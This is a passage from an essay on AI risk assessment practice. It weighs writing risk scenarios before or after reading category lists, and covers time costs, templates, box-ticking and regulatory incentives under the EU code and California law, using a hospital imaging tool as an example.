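Reading the categories first can narrow the stories a team writes. The shortened diagrams similarly narrowed the mechanics' view of why a car won't start, and the harms named in Buçinca and colleagues' unfinished stories shaped the answers. A hospital team that reads "overreliance" first will probably write about doctors who trust the tool too much, and may never consider managers who trust the average waiting time.

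Stories also miss topics, such as the environment and international conflict. The premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site had gaps too, which later reviews, often guided by lists of topics, helped to fill. Checking a list after the stories therefore seems worthwhile, but nobody at the site tried starting with the list.

None of these studies gave one group the categories first and another group the stories first, so they can't show which order works better. They do suggest a reason to start with stories, which is that the mistakes of that order are easier to correct. A team can read the list of categories after writing its stories and fill the gaps, but it can't forget the list once it has read it.

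That argument assumes that the team gets to the second step. If the meeting runs out of time, a team that began with stories may have forgotten something basic that the list would have prompted it to consider. This is a serious concern for a company that might accidentally help somebody build a biological weapon. The hospital can probably start with stories, provided that it books a second meeting to go through the list.

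The hospital could also split its six-person team, with three members writing scenarios before seeing any list while the other three go through the subdomains. The team would then compare results and write scenarios for any important risk that only the second group had found. Each group might know less than the full team, so both should include someone who works in the department. A company could do something similar under the EU code, which allows it to interview members of the public before it compiles its list.

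### Time, cost and box-ticking

Using both methods takes longer than using one. The chest-scan team needs 72 minutes to go through the 24 subdomains. If ten of them seem relevant and each gets a scenario that takes 15 minutes, the total is 3 hours and 42 minutes. A scenario for every subdomain would bring it to more than seven hours. Selecting first is sensible, but the team then drops some categories before anyone has imagined how they might apply.

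Companies covered by the EU code have much more work to do. The European Commission suggests at least 20 working days for designing and running the model tests for most systemic risks. The four fixed risks would take 80 working days if a company tested for them one at a time, though it can work on several at once. There is no comparable figure for writing scenarios, so a company under pressure to release a model could easily spend less time on them. Small and medium-sized companies may report in less detail.

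Templates reduce the work of writing scenarios. METR wrote one for a draft of the EU code, with sample scenarios under each category for developers to adapt. This could help a small company that has never written a scenario. It could also defeat the purpose, because a copied scenario is another checklist item, and ten companies that copy it will all have considered the same course of events.

Nahar and colleagues observed a team that completed its assessment templates only to satisfy its clients. A second form asking for scenarios would not have helped much, because the team had already built the product and finding a new risk would only have caused it trouble.

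The law can add to the problem. In California, a large developer can face a fine of up to a million dollars for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine should make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise very little, using statements that are hard to violate, such as "we may consider emerging risks".

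It is easier for an inspector to check whether a scenario changed anything than to tell from a well-written one whether anyone thought about it. Under the EU code, a new kind of attacker in a scenario should lead to a different test, and an inspector could ask to see that test. Similarly, the hospital could write beside each scenario what it did as a result. The entry for the month-long wait, for example, should give a maximum waiting time and the name of the person who checks it.
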